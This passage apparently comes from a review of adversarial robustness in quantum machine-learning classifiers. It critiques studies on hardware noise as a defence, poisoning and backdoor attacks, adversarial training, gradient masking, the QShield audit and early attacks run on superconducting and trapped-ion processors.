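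Under strong noise, the classifier was already guessing before the attack, so the attack could not lower its accuracy further. This is why strong noise looks like a perfect defence in the last column. At a noise strength of 0.1, the classifier got four more of the 200 test images right under attack than it did without noise, but seven fewer right when there was no attack.

Maußner and Reers replaced depolarizing noise with noise models of three IBM processors. Their classifier has four qubits and 16 layers with data re-uploading, and it classifies 8 × 8 images as one of four symbols. They trained it on 200 images and tested it on 50. The attack was PGD with ten steps of 0.01 and a perturbation limit of 0.1. Without noise, the attack cut accuracy from 98% to 48%. With noise in both training and testing, accuracy was between 92% and 96% before the attack and 40%, 26% or 12% after it, depending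 on the processor.

Noise did not protect the classifier here, but these results do not show that it did harm either. For one of the three noise models, Maußner and Reers list two results, 40% and 14%, for an undefended classifier with the same design. This gap of 13 out of 50 images is nearly as wide as the whole range between processors, so chance differences in training may explain much of that range. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs.

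Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025) survey the widest range of attacks in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review that includes their own experiments. They ran FGSM and PGD only in ideal simulations, because running these attacks under noise would have required too much computation. Under PGD, a two-layer, angle-encoded classifier of digits kept 48% of its accuracy with perturbations limited to 0.01, and 4% with a limit of 0.1. With amplitude encoding, the figures were 27% and 3%. Their results on noise are for other attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data or the circuit.

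### Attacks on the training data and the circuit

The classifiers of Nowmi and colleagues have nine qubits and between two and 50 layers of gates, followed by a classical layer that turns the nine outputs into class scores. They classify either handwritten digits, in ten classes, or Android malware, in 23. The inputs had to be compressed to nine numbers for angle encoding and 512 for amplitude encoding. All the classifiers were trained without noise. In the noisy tests, the simulator applied depolarizing noise with a strength of 0.01 to the gates.

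This much noise is enough to make a deep circuit useless. Under the paper's definition, each error multiplies the affected qubit's output by about 0.987, so a hundred errors in a row leave about a quarter of it. On the digits, where guessing would give 10%, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 23.6% for a ten-layer, angle-encoded classifier and from 92.6% to 9.7% for a 50-layer, amplitude-encoded one.

Nowmi and colleagues measure robustness mainly by relative accuracy, which is accuracy after an attack divided by accuracy without one under the same noise. This ratio can be misleading when noise lowers the accuracy without an attack. One attack mislabels half the training examples. For a ten-layer malware classifier, relative accuracy under this attack was 0.91 without noise and 3.33 with it, which would mean the attack tripled accuracy under noise. The attacked classifier was right about 50% of the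 time without noise and 16% with it. The ratio is high only because the unattacked classifier scored 4.9% under noise. Nowmi and colleagues warn that ratios above 1 do not indicate robustness.

The same problem affects Nowmi and colleagues' main example of an attack that noise weakens, quantum indiscriminate data poisoning (QUID). QUID gives a training example the label of the class whose encoded states are furthest from its own. With amplitude encoding and half the labels poisoned, relative accuracy was 0.09 to 0.26 without noise and 0.52 to 0.78 with it. They attribute this to noise disrupting the geometric pattern of states on which the attack relies. But when the ratios are multiplied by the clean accuracies, the poisoned two-layer digit classifier was right about 12% of the time without noise and 14% with it, and the 50-layer one 15% and 10%. The attack's success rate, which they report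 separately, also rose under noise in four of the six cases, so the evidence that noise weakens the attack is thin.

Their results for a backdoor attack are more informative. The attacker adds a faint pattern to some training images so that the trained classifier assigns any image with that pattern to a class the attacker chose. The backdoor still worked more than 95% of the time under noise when the classifier used amplitude encoding and two or ten layers, and at least 30% of the target class was poisoned.

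With angle encoding, noise could either weaken or strengthen a backdoor. For a ten-layer malware classifier, it reduced the backdoor's success rate from 63% to 4%, while the accuracy of the corresponding clean classifier fell only from 49% to 42%. This is the clearest case in the study of noise stopping an attack without destroying the classifier. But for a two-layer digit classifier with 10% of the target class poisoned, noise raised the success rate from 10% to 91%. Nowmi and colleagues suggest that noise pushes predictions towards a few classes, which helps the attacker if the target class is one of them.

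A third attack, QTrojan, did not work in Nowmi and colleagues' tests. It inserts gates around the encoding step that force the qubits into a fixed state, so the classifier outputs a fixed class. Its inventors reported complete success with two and four classes. In Nowmi and colleagues' tests with ten and 23 classes, its success rate without noise was at most 17% and 7%, against about 10% and 4% for guessing. The rates stayed near those levels under noise. Nowmi and colleagues call noise a natural defence here too, but the attack had already failed without noise, so these results cannot show that noise defends against it.

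Their overall verdict, that noise is an unreliable defence, fits the backdoor results well. It does not settle whether noise hinders FGSM or PGD.

### Adversarial training under noise

The two studies that combined noise with adversarial training reached different conclusions about whether the training works. Maußner and Reers compared two mixtures of training images. With 10% adversarial examples, accuracy under PGD was 44%, 52% and 48% on the three noise models. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, it rose to 84% on the first model. Training on clean images alone gave 40% in one run and 14% in the other.

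An improvement from 22 to 42 correct images out of 50 is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. But the classifier trained on the equal mixture had both a larger share of adversarial examples and twice as many training images, because Maußner and Reers added 200 images to the original 200. For the 10% mixture, they replaced some of the original images instead.

Without noise, the equal mixture gave 92%. Maußner and Reers conclude that noise hinders the defence, but the gap between 84% and 92% is four images, which sampling error alone could explain. They also tried a penalty on large input gradients, which gave 64% with noise. Such a penalty may increase robustness, but it can also cause gradient masking, where small gradients make the attack fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

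Winderl and colleagues found no significant benefit from adversarial training, with or without noise. Several differences from Maußner and Reers's study could explain this. Winderl and colleagues trained their digit classifiers against only three steps of PGD, stopped training at a preset loss, and used some training attacks as small as 0.01. Maußner and Reers trained and tested with the same limit of 0.1. The circuits also differed, with one study using amplitude encoding and the other re-uploading. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is unknown. Differences in noise are unlikely to be the explanation, because their results also differ for classifiers without noise.

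### Why uniform noise changes no prediction

Du and colleagues' lemma about depolarizing noise extends to any noise that multiplies every output z by the same factor u, between 0 and 1. The sign of z stays the same, so given enough shots, every prediction does too. LaRose and Coyle (2020) also proved the depolarizing case in *Robust data encodings for quantum classifiers*.

In a hypothetical example with a clean input at z = 0.8 and noise with u = 0.5, one attack lowers the noiseless output to 0.1, and a stronger one lowers it to −0.1.

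| Input | z without noise | p without noise | z with noise | p with noise | Predicted class in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.70 | First |
| Weaker attack | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.525 | First |
| Stronger attack | −0.1 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.475 | Second |

The stronger attack succeeds with and without noise. But it changes p by 0.45 in the noiseless circuit and by only 0.225 in the noisy one, so measuring robustness by the change in p makes the noisy classifier look twice as robust.

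The effect is larger on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, who credit hardware noise with making their classifier more robust, define sensitivity as the change in log-odds per unit of perturbation. For small perturbations, they show that uniform noise multiplies this sensitivity by

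C = u(1 − z²) / (1 − u²z²)

which is below 1 for any u below 1. In the example, C is 0.5 × 0.36 / 0.84, or about 0.21, so sensitivity falls to 21% of its noiseless value. Part of this drop comes from the scale itself. Log-odds change quickly when p is near 0 or 1 and slowly when it is near 0.5, and noise moves every output towards 0.5. At the decision boundary, where z = 0, the same noise lowers sensitivity only to 50%.

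Meanwhile, the certificate falls from 0.2 to about 0.04, as it always does when noise lowers p₁ from 0.9 to 0.7. The noise has changed no labels, but it has made the classifier almost five times more robust as measured by sensitivity and almost five times less robust as measured by the certificate.

Uniform noise does not affect FGSM or PGD if the simulator computes exact gradients. In a two-class classifier, it multiplies all components of the input gradient by the same positive number, and both attacks use only the signs of those components. They produce the same adversarial images at every noise level, so robust accuracy can't change. If robust accuracy does change in an exact simulation with fixed settings, the noise is not uniform.

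Uniform noise increases the number of shots needed. LaRose and Coyle note that this number grows as 1/ε², where ε is the distance of the measured probability from one half, so halving an output near the boundary quadruples the shots required. An output of 0.1 is three standard errors from zero after about 900 shots, and an output of 0.05 after about 3,600. For the clean input in the example, halving the output from 0.8 to 0.4 takes about nine times the shots, because measurements also scatter more at 0.4. Gradients also take more shots to measure, so an attack that fails under noise for this reason may work again with more shots.

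### When noise moves the boundary

Simulated noise often does not affect all parts of a classifier's output equally. If depolarizing errors occur on individual qubits between gates, some contributions to the output pass through more errors than others. Suppose an output of 0.1 is the sum of two parts, 0.4 and −0.3. If noise halves the first part and reduces the second by a tenth, the output becomes 0.2 − 0.27 = −0.07. Its sign has changed, so the input is assigned to a different class.

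This must be close to what happened to the classifier of aeroplanes and trucks. In an exact calculation, uniform noise would have left accuracy at 82.5%, but accuracy fell to 49%. In the same experiments, the average distance guaranteed by Du and colleagues' theorem for the classifier of 1s and 9s fell from 0.024 at a noise strength of 0.1 to 0.00006 at 0.9, although it should rise if the noise is uniform and the circuit stays the same. The noise strengths may also be defined differently from those in the theorem. Under Winderl and colleagues' definition, a strength of 0.75 already makes a qubit completely random, and 0.9 reverses the sign of its output.

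The argument can fail even under uniform noise if a classical layer follows the measurement. Such a layer normally adds a fixed bias to each class score, and noise shrinks the measured outputs but not the biases. Suppose one class has a score of 2z, where z is a measured output, and another has a constant score of 0.5. At z = 0.4 the first class wins with 0.8, but if noise halves z, its score drops to 0.4 and it loses. This may be one reason why the classifiers of Nowmi and colleagues, which were trained without noise, lost so much accuracy when tested with it.

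Relaxation, the decay of |1⟩ towards |0⟩, favours class 0. LaRose and Coyle show that if relaxation of strength γ acts just before measurement, an input in class 1 keeps its label only if its probability of being measured as 1 without noise is above 1/(2(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.1, this threshold is 0.556, so an input with a probability of 0.54 changes class without any attack. No input in class 0 changes class. Zhang and colleagues assume in their noise formula that the circuit's layers scramble the direction of relaxation enough for this bias to average out. That is reasonable for random circuits but may not hold for trained ones.

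Unequal readout errors have a similar effect. The 20 qubits that Zhang and colleagues used have median readout fidelities of 0.959 for |0⟩ and 0.891 for |1⟩. If the true probability of 0 is p, a qubit with these values reports 0 with probability

0.959p + 0.109(1 − p) = 0.109 + 0.85p

This equals 0.5 when p is 0.46, so the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.46 without a correction. (Zhang and colleagues did correct their results for readout errors.) An attack that lowers p from 0.9 to 0.48 succeeds on the ideal circuit but fails on the uncorrected device. An attack that raises p from 0.3 to 0.47 fails on the ideal circuit but succeeds on the uncorrected device. The shift makes the first class harder to attack and the second easier, so a test with more images from the first class would show a gain in robustness.

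LaRose and Coyle state that readout errors leave all labels unchanged if each result is more often right than wrong. But their proof uses an equation that holds only when both results have the same error rate.

Uniform noise increases the effect of a fixed bias. If noise first halves every output, the same readout errors move the boundary to p = 0.42 on the noiseless scale. If noise reduces every output to a tenth, the boundary moves to p = 0.1, and the classifier assigns almost everything to one class. Attacks on inputs from that class then nearly always fail. On a test set with equal numbers from two classes, accuracy would be close to 50% with or without an attack.

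All of this assumes that the settings θ stay fixed. Training under noise usually changes the settings and therefore the boundary, partly because noise changes how strongly each example influences training. With the cross-entropy loss and no noise, the loss gradient with respect to the output probability is about ten times as large for an example whose correct class has a probability of 0.1 as for one with a probability of 0.99. With u = 0.5, the ratio is only about 2.5, so difficult examples have less relative influence. The resulting classifier may be more or less robust, and the argument about signs does not determine which.

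### What a noise simulation can establish

For a specified circuit and kind of noise, a simulation can show which inputs relaxation moves into another class, which class readout errors favour and how many shots a weakened output needs. It can also disprove general claims. The results for aeroplanes and trucks, for example, show that noise described as depolarizing can change predictions.

To establish that noise makes a classifier harder to fool, a simulation must show that an attacker needs to change the same images more, while the classifier still classifies the clean images correctly. A smaller response to an attack or a higher relative accuracy is not enough. Winderl and colleagues came closest, because they measured accuracy over a range of attack sizes.

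Researchers also need to separate the effects of noise during training from those of noise during use. This requires training one classifier with noise and one without, then testing each with and without noise. Winderl and colleagues and Nowmi and colleagues trained only without noise, whereas Maußner and Reers tested each classifier only under the conditions it was trained in.

A simulation cannot show how a processor will respond to errors missing from the noise model, and such errors matter more for attacked images than for clean ones. Most clean images lie some distance from a well-trained classifier's decision boundary, so a small error in the noise model rarely changes their predicted class. An attack that makes the smallest possible change moves an image just across the boundary, where a shift of 0.04 in p, as in the readout example, can decide whether the attack succeeds.

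## Attacks and classical controls that test simulated defences

Some claims of robustness fail before anyone tests them on a quantum processor, either because a stronger simulated attack breaks the defence or because an ordinary neural network with the same additional features does just as well. The reason to check for both comes from classical machine learning, where attacks broke a group of defences in 2018.

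### Masked gradients in classical defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors had reported that all nine resisted white-box attacks, but none had a robustness certificate. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

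The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three ways a defence can mask gradients. It can include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel value. It can make random choices, so that the gradient differs each time. Or it can run a network many times in a row, feeding each output back in, which makes gradients explode or vanish. In all three cases, the attacker only needs a better gradient. With rounding, for example, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged, because it nearly does.

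Randomness requires averaging. Suppose a model draws a random number r before each prediction. A gradient computed for one draw shows how to fool the model with that draw, but the next prediction will use another. The attacker therefore computes the gradient for M separate draws and follows the average:

g = (1/M) · Σ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y, rₘ)

Averaging the gradient over M random draws shrinks its random part as 1/√M, to about a third with ten draws, and leaves the direction that raises the loss on average. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. Shot noise creates a similar problem for an attacker who measures gradients on a quantum processor.

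Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences that inject random noise often appear robust because they mask gradients. Many researchers relied on a checklist of five warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack that works better than an iterative one. Popovic and colleagues showed that masking can occur without these signs, so a defence that passes the checklist still needs to be tested with attacks designed against it.

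### The QShield audit

Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *QShield*, carried out such tests on a defence of their own. Their network, QShield-Net, combines a small simulated quantum circuit with a convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard type of classical network for images. The CNN first calculates a score for each class. The program multiplies these scores by a random matrix, which it draws anew for every prediction, and uses the results as rotation angles for four qubits. CNOT gates, which flip one qubit if another is in the state |1⟩, then entangle the qubits in a chain, in a star or in all pairs. A fourth version has no CNOT gates. After some simulated noise, the probabilities of the first ten or eleven measurement outcomes serve as class probabilities. Finally, a small classical network chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and combines the CNN's probability p_c for each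 class with the circuit's p_q:

p ∝ ( α√p_c + √(1 − α²) · √p_q )²

The program also adds a little random noise to every image before it enters the CNN.

Azimi and colleagues trained the four versions on handwritten digits, abdominal CT slices and colour photographs. They ran eight standard attacks, including FGSM and PGD, on each version and on a CNN without the circuit. In 94 of the 96 comparisons, the attack succeeded less often against QShield-Net than against the CNN. Both exceptions involve a one-pixel attack on the CT slices, which rarely fooled any of the networks. Some differences were very large. Square Attack, which tries random square patches and needs no gradients, fooled the CNN on 30% of the photographs it had classified correctly, but QShield-Net on only 1% to 3%. Based on these results, the first version of the paper presented the design as a defence.

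The current version considers three explanations for the advantage. The quantum processing may make the network harder to fool. The evaluation may be flawed, either because the attacks were too weak or because the randomness interfered with them. Or the advantage may come from classical parts of the design, such as the noise added to the images.

### Entangled qubits with classical statistics

A theorem in the paper rules out the first explanation for QShield-Net's circuits. Rotating a qubit from |0⟩ by the angles θx and θy gives the measurement result 0 with probability (1 + cos θx · cos θy)/2, so before the CNOT gates the four qubits behave like four biased coins. A CNOT gate swaps the outcomes 10 and 11 and leaves 00 and 01 unchanged, so it moves probabilities between outcomes without adding amplitudes together. The final measurement therefore has the same statistics as tossing four coins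 and then turning some of them over depending on how the others fell. The simulated noise also only turns coins over at random, somewhat more often from 1 to 0 than from 0 to 1.

This holds even though the qubits are entangled. If the first qubit is in an equal combination of |0⟩ and |1⟩ and the second is in |0⟩, a CNOT gate produces the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Measuring both qubits gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time. Tossing one coin and writing down the result twice would give the same results.

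The theorem no longer applies if amplitudes can add up or cancel before the measurement, and a single Hadamard gate after the entangling gates is enough to allow this. The gate turns |0⟩ into the equal combination (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, and turns that combination back into |0⟩. A qubit in the equal combination therefore gives 0 or 1 with equal probability if it is measured directly, but always gives 0 if the gate is applied first. A qubit set to |0⟩ or |1⟩ by a coin toss gives random results in both cases. The two qubits have the same outcome probabilities before the gate but different ones after it, so probabilities alone no longer describe the circuit.

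In QShield-Net, the circuit's output does not depend on the image. The program rescales each image's class scores to the same overall length, and the random matrix then turns them in a random direction, which erases the information they held. Azimi and colleagues checked this on 500 images per data set with 100 random matrices each, and found that the average outputs for different classes differed by at most 0.007 in total variation distance.

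The rotation angles are also small, so the qubits stay close to |0⟩ and the outcome 0000, which stands for the first class, is by far the most likely. The circuit never gave this class a probability below 0.78, so it effectively always predicts the digit 0, the bladder or the aeroplane, depending on the data set. In ten of the twelve networks, the CNN part alone recognized at most 26% of the images in the first class, while the complete network recognized between 72% and 100%. The small weighting network had learned during training to rely on the circuit's output for these images.

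The theorem also undermines the claim in the paper's first version that slow simulation adds a layer of defence. Simulating the circuit made nearly all the attacks 18 to 250 times slower than on the CNN, but an attacker can replace the simulation with the formula for coins, which gives the same probabilities to within 3.6 × 10⁻⁷.

### Stronger attacks and matched networks

The standard attacks were too weak. On the digits, PGD took ten steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel at most 20/255 from its random starting point, although the limit allowed changes of up to 32/255 from the original value. With 100 steps and a longer total path, its success rate rose from 33–45% to 74–85% against the four versions of QShield-Net, and from 55% to 91% against the CNN.

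Azimi and colleagues then ran 30 adaptive attacks on QShield-Net, using 500 images from each data set, and took the worst result for each image. Some attacks averaged gradients over the network's randomness, some targeted the weight α, and others used images computed on a copy of the network with the randomness switched off. The researchers ran only 11 attacks on the CNN, because many of the 30 exploit parts that it doesn't have.

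Averaging ten gradients per step raised PGD's success rate by only 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points, so the randomness had not hidden much of the gradient. The randomness hindered Square Attack much more, because that attack keeps a patch only if it worsens the network's score, and it can't judge this reliably when scores fluctuate at random. Even with 5,000 queries per image, ten times as many as before, Square Attack succeeded against the complete networks in at most 13% of cases. Against copies without randomness, it succeeded in 41% to 72%.

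Under all the attacks together, QShield-Net's average lead over the CNN in robust accuracy was between 2.7 and 7.2 points, depending on the data set. On the photographs, its four versions scored between 20% and 25%, and the CNN scored 16%. On the digits, every version scored below 7%, less than the 10% expected from always giving the same answer. Without the images of the digit 0, the lead on the digits shrinks to 0.8 points, which is within the statistical uncertainty.

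Azimi and colleagues retrained the networks, changing one component at a time, to find the source of the remaining lead. The table gives average robust accuracy under a smaller set of strong attacks, with QShield-Net in its chain version.

| Network | Digits | CT slices | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 2.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% |
| CNN with the same input noise | 4.0% | 29.5% | 16.6% |
| QShield-Net | 6.1% | 30.8% | 17.2% |
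| QShield-Net without input noise | 3.0% | 29.2% | 13.1% |
| QShield-Net with equal class probabilities in place of the circuit's output | 4.3% | 36.1% | 15.5% |
| CNN with adversarial training | 93.2% | 68.6% | 59.0% |

With the same input noise, the purely classical network is about as robust as QShield-Net. The remaining gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, which has a standard deviation of 3.7 points for QShield-Net on the digits. The noise explains most of QShield-Net's lead on the photographs, where the standard deviation of the noise is slightly larger than the attack's limit per pixel. It explains less of the lead on the digits, where the attack's limit is more than twelve times as large as on the photographs.

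The circuit did not measurably improve robustness. Replacing its output with equal probabilities for all classes did not make the network significantly less robust on any data set, and made it more robust on the CT slices. Removing the circuit's simulated noise, or making it 20 times stronger, had no clear effect.

Adversarial training had a far greater effect than anything in QShield-Net. The adversarially trained CNN outperformed QShield-Net by 37.8 points on the CT slices, 41.8 on the photographs and 87.1 on the digits, with almost no change in its accuracy on clean images. Azimi and colleagues trained only one such CNN per data set, but these gaps are many times larger than the variation between runs. Winderl and colleagues found no significant benefit from adversarial training for quantum classifiers, but the two results are compatible because the CNN does nearly all the classifying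 in QShield-Net.

### A second circuit that training hardly used

The theorem leaves open whether a circuit outside its scope would help, so Azimi and colleagues carried out a second audit with a different design. They attached a six-qubit circuit with data re-uploading to an adversarially trained network for photographs. The circuit has trainable rotations after its entangling gates, so amplitudes can add up and cancel. Its input also depends on the image, through features that the classical network extracts. The circuit's outputs are multiplied by a trainable factor that starts at zero and then added to the class scores, so training could set how much the circuit contributed. For comparison, they tested two classical components in the circuit's place, one built from sines and cosines and the other a small neural network. Both had more trainable parameters than the circuit.

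The network hardly used the circuit during training. The circuit's average contribution to the class scores peaked early, at no more than 0.036, and a difference of that size between two scores changes the odds between the classes by less than 4%. Under perturbations of up to 8/255, the network's robust accuracy was 45.8% with the circuit and 45.9% with it switched off. The classical components made just as little difference. A network trained without any of these additions did 0.9 points worse than the one with the circuit, but the uncertainty range runs from 0.4 points better to 2.2 points worse.

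This experiment can't show how robust such a circuit would be if the classification depended on it, because the circuit contributed very little beyond what the classical network had already done. Both designs ran only in simulation, the second without shot noise or gate errors. The audit's conclusions therefore apply to these two designs, not to quantum classifiers in general or to physical processors.

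### Other comparisons with classical models

Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, compared classical networks with simulated circuits that do the whole classification themselves. One circuit is an eight-qubit re-uploading classifier like the one in the PennyLane tutorial, and another uses amplitude encoding. The classical models are a small convolutional network and a "Fourier network", which they designed to resemble the re-uploading circuit. The output of such a circuit is a sum of waves in the input x:

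f(x) = Σ [ a_ω cos(ω · x) + b_ω sin(ω · x) ]

The Fourier network calculates a sum of this form on an ordinary computer, with a limited number of trainable frequencies ω, so it is a closer classical control than a standard image network.

All four models learned to classify images of four symbols almost perfectly, but PGD drastically reduced the accuracy of each. Wendlinger and colleagues then tested each model on the images made to fool the others. Images made for the Fourier network lowered the re-uploading circuit's accuracy by 50 percentage points. Attacks hardly transferred to or from the amplitude-encoded classifier.

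These results cast doubt on West and colleagues' suspicion that quantum models might be inherently more robust. In their separate benchmark, attacks made for classical networks failed against quantum classifiers, while attacks made for quantum classifiers also fooled classical networks. Those quantum classifiers used amplitude encoding, and Wendlinger and colleagues' results suggest that the encoding, rather than quantum processing in general, stopped the classical attacks. This explanation is incomplete, because attacks made for Wendlinger and colleagues' own amplitude-encoded model also failed to transfer. Lu and colleagues' amplitude-encoded classifier also lost accuracy on adversarial images made for classical networks. Resistance to transferred attacks is weak evidence of robustness anyway, since PGD still fooled Wendlinger and colleagues' amplitude-encoded classifier when they attacked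 it directly.

The re-uploading classifier was also easier to fool after 100 passes over the training data than after 20, and the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant rose from 73 to 106. A penalty on large encoding weights, which make the gate angles change faster with the pixels, lowered the bound to between 12 and 20, compared with 20 and 25 for the classical models. The penalized circuits also kept more of their accuracy on adversarial images made for the Fourier network. The bounds are useful for ranking the models but are too loose to certify that any of them is robust. Changing all 256 pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation of length 1.6, so even a bound of 12 would allow the outputs to change by 19, far more than the largest change possible.

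*Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) compared the accuracy of 12 quantum models with that of standard classical models on 160 small data sets, in simulation and without attacks. The classical models did better overall, and removing the entanglement from a quantum model often left its accuracy unchanged or improved it.

More recent evidence for an advantage comes from *Hybrid Neural Network Model Defenses* (Yocam, 2026), a dissertation on networks that combine quantum and classical parts. It reports relative gains in robustness of 13% to 18% over classical CNNs. For a CNN with a robust accuracy of 30%, that would be about four or five percentage points, roughly what input noise alone gave the CNN on photographs in the QShield audit. Adversarial training again had a much larger effect, outperforming test-time defences by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8.

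## The first attacks and defences run on quantum processors

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) reported the first attack on a physical quantum classifier in *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*. They trained a classifier on a superconducting processor, fooled it with altered medical images, and then retrained it to classify those images correctly. The attack clearly worked, but it is much less certain that retraining made the classifier harder to fool, because they describe no new attack on the retrained version.

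### Ten superconducting qubits

The experiment used a chain of ten qubits from the processor's 36-qubit square grid. Average gate fidelities were above 99.94% for single-qubit gates and 99.4% for two-qubit gates, measured while gates ran on many qubits at once. The image classifier has 36 two-qubit gates, each with an average error probability of 0.72%. If these errors are independent, about 77% of runs have no two-qubit gate errors. An ideal simulation should therefore describe this circuit fairly well.

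Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish MRI scans of hands from MRI scans of breasts, at 16 × 16 pixels. They avoided amplitude encoding because the entangled state it requires is hard to prepare. Instead, each pixel enters the circuit once, through a rotation angle equal to the pixel's value times a fixed factor, plus a trained offset. Four more rotations have only a trained offset, for a total of 260 trained parameters. The sign of one qubit's output z determines the class. The researchers corrected the measured probabilities for readout errors, which removes most of the boundary shift that a biased readout would cause.

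Training also ran on the processor. Ren and colleagues measured the gradients with the parameter-shift rule, updating the offsets of one qubit at a time on 20 randomly chosen images. One round of training over all ten qubits takes 10,400 shifted circuits. After 20 rounds, the classifier correctly classified 92% of the 500 training images and 97% of the 100 test images.

For the attack, they used an ordinary computer to simulate the trained circuit and change each image step by step in the direction that raised the loss. They then ran 50 of the resulting images on the quantum processor, which misclassified all of them. Even allowing for the small sample, accuracy under this attack was probably below about 7%. Hardware errors can't explain the failure, because the same processor classified clean images with 97% accuracy.

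This was a transfer attack from an ideal copy of the circuit to the physical one, and its success shows that the two shared weaknesses at these error rates. Ren and colleagues note that the procedure needs a high-quality processor, since noise could otherwise spoil images designed on a classical computer. The result is weaker evidence of how small a change can fool the device, because their algorithm keeps raising the loss after an image has crossed the decision boundary and has no fixed limit per pixel like the one in PGD. One altered hand scan had a measured output of −0.26, where any negative value means "breast", so the hardware could have shifted that output by 0.2 without correcting the prediction.

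The processor could have computed the attack as well. A pixel and its offset are added together in the same angle, so the slope of the loss with respect to the pixel is the slope with respect to the offset times a known factor. The measurements used for training therefore already contain the input gradient for each training image. One attack step on 50 new images would have taken about 25,600 circuits, as many as two and a half rounds of training. (*When cheap gradients fail* (2026) examines this kind of cost, with an experiment on an IBM processor.)

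Ren and colleagues did use the processor to compute an attack in a second experiment, where the inputs were quantum states instead of images. They set the ten qubits to alternating 0s and 1s and let them interact for 400 nanoseconds. The qubits either kept traces of the starting pattern (a "localized" state) or lost them (a "thermal" state), depending on how strongly their energies varied along the chain. A classifier with 150 trained settings learned to distinguish the two states almost perfectly.

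The attack rotated each qubit slightly before the interaction, using three angles per qubit. Because there were only 30 angles, the researchers could optimize the attack using gradients measured on the device. They show results for 20 states that the classifier had identified correctly. Under attack, it misclassified all ten localized states and five of the ten thermal ones. The training, the attack and the predictions before and after it all ran on the processor, so a mismatch with a simulator cannot have affected the result.

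These perturbations could be large by the standard of a robustness certificate. Each angle could reach 0.5 radians, and two of the three rotations turn the qubit about the same axis. At their limits, these two alone would reduce each qubit's fidelity with its original state to 0.77, and the fidelity of all ten qubits together to about 0.07. A certificate for a prediction with probability 0.9 covers only states with a fidelity above 0.8. Ren and colleagues instead used a physical criterion, checking that measurements on the individual qubits still looked typical of a localized or thermal state.

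### Testing a retrained classifier on old adversarial examples

To defend the image classifier, Ren and colleagues computed an adversarial version of every training and test image. They added the altered training images, correctly labelled, to the originals, reset all 260 settings to random values and trained again on the processor. Each update used ten original and ten altered images. After about 25 rounds, accuracy approached 100% on both clean and altered test images. The output for the hand scan rose from −0.26 to 0.18, on the correct side of the boundary.

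However, all these altered images had been designed to fool the first classifier. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues formulated it computes new attacks in every round, because a classifier's weak points change with its settings. Ren and colleagues computed the images only once, so they tested the retrained classifier against transfer attacks from the first one.

A toy example shows how such a test can mislead. Suppose every image has two features, both equal to 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, and an attacker may change each feature by up to 0.3. The first classifier uses only the sign of the first feature, so moving that feature from 0.2 to −0.1 flips the prediction. Retraining on these adversarial images can produce a classifier that uses only the sign of the second feature, which the attack left unchanged. This classifier labels all the old adversarial images correctly,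 but an attacker can still fool it every time by changing the second feature.

The experiment does not show that the ten-qubit classifier was this fragile after retraining, but accuracy near 100% on the old images would be expected either way.

In the supplement, Ren and colleagues also tested the retrained classifier on a second type of adversarial image, in which only the pixels showing the body part change. They write that this tests whether the training transfers "from a known adversarial attack to an unknown one in some sense". But these images follow the same gradient as the first type, leaving out the background, and according to the methods section, both types target the original classifier. Neither the paper nor its supplement describes an attack computed from the retrained classifier's settings.

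They make only limited claims, calling the retrained classifier immune to perturbations "generated by the same attacking strategy" and elsewhere to "certain adversarial attacks". The first phrase still goes slightly further than the test, because running the same strategy on the new settings would generate different images. Testing those images would have taken little extra computation. The attack needs only an ordinary computer, and classifying 50 new images takes 50 circuits on the processor, compared with more than 10,000 for a single round of training.

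The same gap affects their second set of images, handwritten 0s and 1s. To save time, they trained only 50 of the 260 settings on these images, and reached 99% accuracy on clean test images. As before, retraining improved accuracy on a prepared set of adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues later studied adversarial training on a larger superconducting processor with 20 qubits.

### One trapped ion

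Jin and colleagues tried to make the classifier robust through its design rather than its training data. Their hardware was one qubit, a single barium ion held in an electric trap.

Jin and colleagues began with a classifier that a simple attack could break. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each image of a handwritten digit to a short list of features, which a one-qubit circuit with data re-uploading then classified. They suspected that the compression step was the weak point, so they replaced it with a convolutional design, which processes the image in small patches. For each patch, a qubit goes through a series of rotations whose angles are weighted sums of the pixels. The measured results form a smaller grid of numbers, which a second layer processes in the same way. One example in the paper has 49 qubits in the first layer and nine in the second. No gate connects the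 qubits, so a single ion can serve as each of them in turn.

Jin and colleagues' main table has nine accuracies labelled "quantum computer". According to the footnotes, only two come from the ion itself, and the other seven, including all the results for three or four digits, come from a noisy simulation adjusted to match the ion trap. The figures for telling 0 from 1 are as follows.

| Classifier | Where it ran | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
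|---|---|---|---|
| With PCA | Ideal simulation | 99.61% | 45.14% |
| With PCA | Noisy simulation | 99.52% | 45.24% |
| Convolutional | Ideal simulation | 98.28% | 90% |
| Convolutional | Trapped ion | 92% | 88% |

The new design's large gain in accuracy under attack, from about 45% to 90%, is a simulated result. There is no measurement from the ion of the PCA classifier's accuracy under attack, so the two designs cannot be compared on hardware.

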